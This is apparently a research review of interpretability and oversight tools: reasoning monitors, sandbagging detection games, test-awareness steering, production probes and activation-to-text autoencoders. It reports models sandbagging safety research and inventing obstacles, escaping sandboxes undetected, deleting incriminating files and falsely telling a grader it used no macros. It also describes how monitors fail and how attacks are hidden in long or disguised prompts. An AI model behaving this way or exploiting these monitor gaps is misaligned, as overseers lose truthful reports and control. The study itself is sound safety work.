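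Something like sandbagging has since appeared without anyone deliberately training it in. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's report that Astra had been abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning showed no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. When OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on those described as safety research and 16% on those described as capabilities work.

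An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Astra may have treated the safety tasks as dubious and underperformed instead of openly refusing. Either way, people first noticed the problem in its work, and a comparison of outputs confirmed it. A black-box method can therefore still catch what a monitor reading the reasoning misses, if someone already suspects which two conditions to compare.

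### When the baseline gets worse

An interpretability tool has to beat the best simpler method, which for AI agents has usually been to have another model read the agent's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in practical settings, this worked better than monitoring only the agent's actions. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called readable reasoning a unique opportunity for oversight but warned that it may be fragile.

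In March 2026, monitoring models' written reasoning still looked fairly robust. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which models had to follow instructions about what to write while thinking, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most models managed this less than 10% of the time. One broke its instruction, noticed, and used the forbidden word four more times. OpenAI called this good news, since models that can't control their reasoning may also be unable to disguise it.

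That reassuring result no longer held by the end of the year. When the reasoning ran to 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or word fragments), GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. Financial Express reports a figure of 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change that UK AISI found in its own tests of unreleased models. Taylor and colleagues write that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

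The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. According to 凤凰网科技, that figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, and the version tested had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

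OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examines what affects how much a model can do without writing down its reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Models that got better at predicting text during initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the written reasoning.

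If this is right, much of the decline comes from what developers do to make models more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about text prediction from a wider range of evidence.

But these two measures are also proxies, and OpenAI calls them imperfect. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Trends in the measures have also been a poor guide. The March study found that reinforcement learning reduced control over reasoning more than tenfold, while the November study found that it can increase that control. Both may be right, since they covered different models, but extending the March trend would have predicted a further decrease.

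The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's final output. Other training had degraded the reasoning of three test models, and the extra stage made it easier to monitor in all three. The reward uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. It is unknown whether this would work on a frontier model that has reason to conceal something. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour takes long reasoning or is hard to disguise, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

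When a model hides more, comparing white-box tools only with their baselines can mislead. Suppose that on today's model, a monitor that reads the reasoning catches 90% of sabotage and a probe catches 80%. On a later model that hides more, the monitor catches 40% and the probe 60%. The probe has gone from 10 points behind to 20 points ahead, and a paper could truthfully report that interpretability now beats the baseline. Yet the probe misses twice as much sabotage as before, and the developer's best available detector now catches 60% instead of 90%.

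Probes and monitors may also decline together. Bakker and Anwar's extra training made both better at predicting unsafe answers, which suggests that some of what a probe detects depends on the reasoning being informative. But a model that does more of its reasoning in its activations could give a probe more to detect. No one has measured which effect is larger, though OpenAI is looking into activation monitoring as an alternative.

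### What a more predictive test would include

Any such test should keep two features of the sandbagging game, a team that is trying to win and benign models that can trigger false alarms. But the game included far too few models to measure reliability. Suppose the blue team had caught both sandbaggers and cleared all three benign models. Even if the models had been a random sample, that perfect result would have been consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true recall as low as 22% or a false-positive rate as high as 63%. Catching 20 out of 20 sandbaggers would raise the lower limit on recall to 86%.

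The teams should also play repeated rounds, with the red team learning after each one what the detector caught. If a detector's recall falls from 90% to 60% and then settles near 55%, the easy countermeasures have weakened it but the rest have had little effect. If recall instead falls from 95% to 50% to 10%, the detector did better in the first round, but its recall has not levelled off. Averaging recall over the rounds would hide this difference.

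Each round needs fresh models, because the auditors already know the old ones and a detector tuned on those may be fitted to their quirks. Ideally the models would come from several developers and have different reasons to underperform. Taylor and colleagues suggest implanting knowledge through synthetic documents, then testing whether a model can sandbag undetected without a ready-made sandbagging policy. People can't run these games often, since one phase took 160 person-hours. AI investigators could play many more, but Taylor and colleagues still consider humans better at detection.

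Finally, the detector must never have played a part in training the models it tests. Otherwise a low score might mean only that the model had learned to produce low scores. Developers could use a detector in training by accident, much as OpenAI accidentally graded its models' written reasoning. They could also do so indirectly, by training several versions of a model and releasing the one with the best detector score.

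Even this test would use human opponents in place of a schemer. They are stronger than a schemer in some ways, since they can retrain a model's weights, while a model can mostly just choose what to do. A detector that fails against them might therefore still catch a real schemer. But a far more capable system might find blind spots that no person would think of, and it could wait for months until the stakes were worth the risk, so a pass would show only that these people could not beat the detector in the time they had.

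The test would also cover only concealment that someone can undo. The referee knew Cedar was underperforming only because its scores recovered when it was given a password, and without that proof the red team could not have entered it as a sandbagger. A model that hid an ability for its own reasons would have no password, and if it hid the ability well enough, the people choosing models for the next round might enter it as benign.

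## What earlier results forecast about later models

Researchers first tried several interpretability tools on weaker models, and developers have since used them on strong ones, so we can now check some older inferences from one generation of models to the next. Hardly anyone wrote these forecasts down in advance, so "forecast" here means what a reasonable reader would have concluded from the earlier result. This definition leaves some room for hindsight bias.

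### Steering finds a use

In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, by subtracting its activations on the word "Hate" from those on "Love" and adding the difference to its activations as it wrote. This made its text more affectionate. The demonstration was striking, but a modern chatbot will also change its tone when asked.

Wu and colleagues made that comparison systematically in *AxBench* (2025), which tests how well a method gets a model to work a named concept into its answers. Simple baselines beat SAEs, and prompting often beat methods that edit activations. Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), where they used a supervised procedure to choose and label the features and got SAEs close to the benchmark's fine-tuning reference. Even so, a reader of the benchmark in early 2025 could fairly have concluded that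 steering was clever but had no practical use.

Researchers found a use for interpretability later that year, on a problem that prompting handles awkwardly. Anthropic wanted to know how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it didn't recognise tests, but telling the model "this is not a test" might not convince it, since a tester could write that too. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives two reasons to suspect that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour. As training went on, the model said more often that it was being tested. And when the team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare an early version with the final one, features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activation had increased most on the alignment tests.

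The team then tried 14 directions. Ten were SAE features and four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." For each pair, the calculation is

v = activation at the end of the first prompt − activation at the end of the second

steered activation = x − αv

where x is the model's activation at any point in the text and α sets the strength. CAFT, the training method described earlier, removes whatever component an activation has along a direction. Steering subtracts the same amount everywhere. With v = [1, 0] and α = 2, an activation of [3, 4] becomes [1, 4], but [0, 4] becomes [−2, 4]. Steering can therefore push a model beyond having no opinion about fiction and towards treating the situation as real.

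| Test | Unsteered model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, most effective direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios with a chance to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The well-known rise from 0% to about 8% came from the most effective direction on one test. Most other directions raised the rate on that test to between 1% and 5%, or not at all. The 100 scenarios also closely resembled ones from Sonnet's training, so the model may have had an unusually good chance to learn to recognise them.

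Anthropic notes that even the steered model behaved no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 scenarios. The two rates are too close for the comparison to mean much, because the steered model's eight cases in 100 are consistent with a true rate from roughly 4% to 15%. The sabotage test is more convincing. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in it more than 40% of the time, so much of the newer model's improvement appears to be real. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, reaches a similar conclusion because the model's behaviour also improved in test situations that it could just as easily meet in deployment.

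### Whether the direction caused the misbehaviour

Steering a model hard enough in any direction might make it misbehave. To check this, Anthropic steered with ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced talk of testing by less than the chosen ones did, and they produced no misaligned actions. This is a better control for the SAE directions than for the directions from prompt pairs, because the team didn't scale the prompt-pair directions to a standard length.

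The tuning also leaves some doubt, because Anthropic adjusted the strength by trial and error to get the largest visible effects without making the text incoherent. If those effects included misbehaviour, this is close to the tuning that Google DeepMind warns against.

A more specific worry is that v might be a mixture, such as the average of a direction for "this is a test" and one for "behave ethically". Subtracting it would then remove some of the model's ethics along with its suspicion, and any resulting misbehaviour would not be evidence of how the model acts in deployment. Comparing v with random directions can't detect this problem, because a random direction is unlikely to overlap much with the ethics direction. Training could have created the mixture if Sonnet learned to behave well largely in scenarios that looked staged.

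Anthropic thinks it's unlikely that the subtraction removed ethics in general, but can't rule it out. None of the prompt pairs mentions good or bad conduct, and the SAE features don't seem to encode it. The subtraction also caused no misbehaviour on the financial-crimes test, where a general loss of ethics would probably have caused at least some. There is contrary evidence in one transcript, where the steered model deleted files that incriminated it and never discussed the decision. Unsteered models that misbehave on these tests usually do discuss it. Anthropic suggests that the steering may simply have damaged the model's reasoning.

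The best support comes from a study of o3 and o4-mini by OpenAI and Apollo Research. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, they edited models' written reasoning, and covert misbehaviour rose when they removed mentions of testing and fell when they added them. This suggests that recognising a test can change behaviour in other companies' models too. The experiment used no steering direction, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's directions isolated that recognition.

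Nobody knows the true rate that steering was supposed to reveal in Sonnet, so a model organism would allow a cleaner check. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently during evaluations. The experimenter knows how such a model acts when it detects no test, and can see whether steering restores that behaviour or produces a different one.

Steered Sonnet mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and did not pursue goals of its own. The result therefore concerns models that behave better when they notice a test. A schemer would do this, but an honest model might too, if noticing the test reminded it of its principles.

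### What later models did with the same tests

The problem recurred immediately with Claude Haiku 4.5. Its system card, quoted by the blogger Willison, omits the full results for three families of extreme scenarios because the model kept recognising them as tests. Anthropic repeated the steering method on Claude Opus 4.6, using directions derived from a prompt about being tested and a matched control. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model showed almost no awareness of being tested on six of nine alignment tests before steering. On the other three, subtracting the directions more strongly steadily reduced both the awareness that the model expressed in writing and the awareness that Anthropic's activation-reading tool detected.

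This is a successful forecast from one model to a stronger one, at least for suppressing awareness. It doesn't settle how much misbehaviour the awareness was hiding, though The Decoder reports that Anthropic saw behaviour in Opus 4.6 similar to what OpenAI and Apollo had found.

All this work assumes that models behave better when they notice a test, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case where models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings *more* often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI thinks this depends partly on what a model believes the test is for. For example, a model might ignore a warning because it thinks the test measures persistence. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for ranking models even though it didn't accurately measure how often they would respect warnings in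 production.

### Probes leave the laboratory

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's ordinary probe for harmful requests scored an AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Less than a year later, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reported that prompt length was the main problem when the company built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Users can give Gemini prompts of up to about a million tokens, and an attacker can hide one harmful request among whole repositories of harmless code.

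| Detector | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

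The linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose an attack consists of ten tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens the average is 2, which looks harmful. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens it is −0.94, which looks harmless, although the attack hasn't changed. (An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that seem important, but a long prompt can still swamp them.)

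MultiMax uses only the highest-scoring tokens, so extra text can't dilute an attack, but it does add chances for a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set it off 59% of the time. One version of MultiMax flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The team's chosen design averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. In the example, this gives 5 at either length, and it is less sensitive to a single odd token.

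Scores on short attacks barely predicted how the probes would perform on long ones. The attention probe and the rolling-window probe were 1.4 percentage points apart on short attacks and 85 points apart on long ones. Kumar's lie-detection benchmark had the same weakness.

The new designs did not solve deliberate evasion. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised each attack request as part of a story, the rolling-window probe missed 42% of them. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Their findings still informed the probes that Google put into production. In their tests, the best arrangement used the probe for the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the remaining 8%. This made fewer errors than either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide.

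Anthropic arrived at a similar arrangement for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout every conversation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score combines the probe's and the classifier's scores.

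Using this probe in production raised a different problem, because it has to score a conversation while Claude is still writing, but its training labels describe whole conversations. Two conversations might open with the same harmless chemistry and only one of them turn dangerous. Ordinary training would give the shared opening an intermediate score. The team instead weighted the error at each position by exp(score ÷ τ), where τ is a constant. Positions that the probe scores as harmless then hardly count, while confident false alarms are penalized heavily. The team also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a refusal.

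In a month's trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The paper's comparison is with Anthropic's first published system, which flagged 0.38%, but two more recent systems without probes flagged only 0.036% and 0.038%. The probe's clearest benefit was cutting the extra computing about eightfold compared with the better of those two systems. The evidence for a security benefit is weaker. Paid attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, against five in 569,000 for the two-stage system without a probe. If both systems were equally secure, attackers would still find one or fewer weaknesses in 198,000 attempts about half the time.

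The earlier arithmetic about using two checks in a row assumed that their errors were independent. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so a classifier is better paired with a probe than with a second classifier. However, they measured this on attacks by humans. A model that altered its activations and its answers together might fool both checks.

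These systems face opponents who really want to defeat them, which most lie-detection tests lack. But the opponents are users, and the model whose activations the probe reads has no reason to hide what it has understood. The developers also know what they are looking for and had experts label examples of it.

### Activations as text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are the newest tool that has moved from experiments into audits. Their training adjusts both copies of the model, the one that describes an activation h and the one that rebuilds it, to reduce

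average of |h − rebuilt(z)|²

The finished tools account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The formula rewards a description only for helping the second copy, not for being true. Most of the evidence that the descriptions mean what they appear to mean comes from separate checks.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 tests, applying it to 50 random tokens from each response. They counted a response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. More than 5% of responses qualified in ten of the tests, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Anthropic puts the figure at 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

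The measure marks a response as aware if any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, so even rare errors can inflate it. If the tool wrongly mentioned a test in only 0.35% of descriptions, and these errors were independent, it would mark 16% of responses as aware. The low figure for real conversations makes it unlikely that such errors explain the result, unless they are more common on text that resembles a test. The measure also moved as expected when the team steered the model towards or away from awareness, and it tended to fall when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic.

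The tool can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In a blackmail scenario, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the tool detected that suspicion, partly because the tool sampled only 50 tokens from a long response. But the tool also missed the suspicion in tokens right next to where the model had written it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model believes anything.

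False statements are common in the tool's output. One output included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of a text that did not contain it, and another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage never mentioned. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs over several tokens is more likely to be true. The team could establish this only for claims about the text, because those can be checked against the text itself. Auditors need claims about what the model is thinking, and nobody has known correct answers to check those against.

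The wording of a description can also mislead. In one test, a rigged tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to a sum, and the model reported the right answer without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the moment of the answer, so the team concluded that the model was registering the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone.

Even so, the tool has helped find causes nobody had identified. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept referring to the idea that the user's first language was Russian, well before any obvious clue. The team guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview broke an instruction not to use macros and added a variable declaring that it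 had used none. The descriptions mentioned misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its output.

In the old auditing game with Claude Haiku 3.5, investigators who saw no training data found the hidden goal in 12–15% of attempts with the tool and less than 3% without it. This is progress on the weakness that Google DeepMind had pointed out in the original game, but the team trained the tool at a layer where earlier research had already located the relevant concept. Versions trained at a later layer mentioned individual quirks but never the idea of reward models, and an auditor with a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

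The rhyming example shows that a result may only partly carry over to a later model. Earlier work had found that Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes, and Opus 4.6 does so too. In Haiku, replacing the activation at the end of the first line with one rebuilt from an edited description reliably changed the rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". The same replacement had no effect in Opus, though adding the difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions worked about half the time. The team had chosen a better layer for Haiku, which may explain the gap.

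Running the tool on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, because it generates roughly 500 tokens about each activation. An agent's transcript can be far longer, so someone has to choose which tokens to run it on.

### What Anthropic's team chose to do next

In December 2026, Lindsey explained how these experiences had changed the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had long aimed for a complete account of networks, breaking them down into understandable parts and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, but turning activations into text has proved tractable. The team now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that turn activations into text, although the team does not consider them reliable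 enough to be a main line of defence.

Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier. The similar shift by two leading teams is some evidence of which methods have worked, but teams also set priorities by what they need. For example, people investigating the real cyber incidents that Lindsey cites already know that something went wrong, and mostly want to know what the model was thinking.

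### Scoring the forecasts

| What a weaker model or simpler test suggested | What happened later | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Steering will change the behaviour of much stronger models | It did in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Held |
| SAE directions won't beat simpler ones at steering | A single pair of prompts did at least as well on Sonnet 4.5, without a controlled comparison | Held, weakly |
| Probes that catch short harmful requests will catch them in production | Older designs missed 88–99% of attacks in long prompts | Failed |
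| Probes can serve as a cheap first filter | After redesign, Google and Anthropic both built working systems | Held |
| A model that writes a couplet plans the rhyme | Opus 4.6 does, like Haiku 3.5 | Held |
| Replacing one activation will change that rhyme | It worked in Haiku 3.5 and not in Opus 4.6 | Failed |
| Interpretability tools can help trace a flaw to a cause nobody has named | They led to the faulty data behind Opus 4.6's language switching | Held, in a few cases |
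| Suppressing test awareness reveals how a model behaves in deployment | Nobody knows the true rate for Sonnet 4.5 | Untested |
| These tools will catch a model that schemes and hides it | No confirmed case to try them on | Untested |

Steering and probing kept working as general methods on stronger models, but a specific probe design and a specific edit did not. A prediction in 2024 that probes would be useful in production would have been right, even though a 2024 probe deployed unchanged would have missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. Developers at Google found this fault by testing on long attacks that they could write themselves, which may not be possible for future scheming.

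Five of the seven tested forecasts held. The seven are not a random sample of all such forecasts, and dividing the rows differently would change the count. Even with a random sample, five out of seven would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between 29% and 96%.

The record also favors successes. A company that learns nothing from using a tool in an audit has little reason to write it up, and in most of these cases the company that built the tool also judged it. Researchers seldom try a method on a stronger model after it has done poorly on a weaker one, so the record can't show how often a poor result on a proxy task was misleading. Jørgensen and Hansen's result suggests that this happens, since the SAEs that did so badly on AxBench improved greatly with better-chosen features. SAE-based probes, which failed on unfamiliar data, had no such reversal.

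In almost every success, researchers already knew what they were looking for. Google and Anthropic could list the requests they wanted to block, and the auditors of Sonnet 4.5 already suspected test awareness because the model talked about it. Probes did well at detecting sabotage by agents, but researchers had requested that sabotage. The language switching is the best exception, though even there the odd behaviour was easy to see and only its cause was unknown.

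None of the models was a confirmed schemer. Anthropic looked for signs of strategic deception in Sonnet 4.5 and found none among the features that had grown during training, but warned that the search was far from conclusive. Such a result can't distinguish an honest model from a schemer that the tool missed. The closest to a positive case is Mythos Preview's false statement about macros, which a careful reader of the code could have caught without examining the model's activations.
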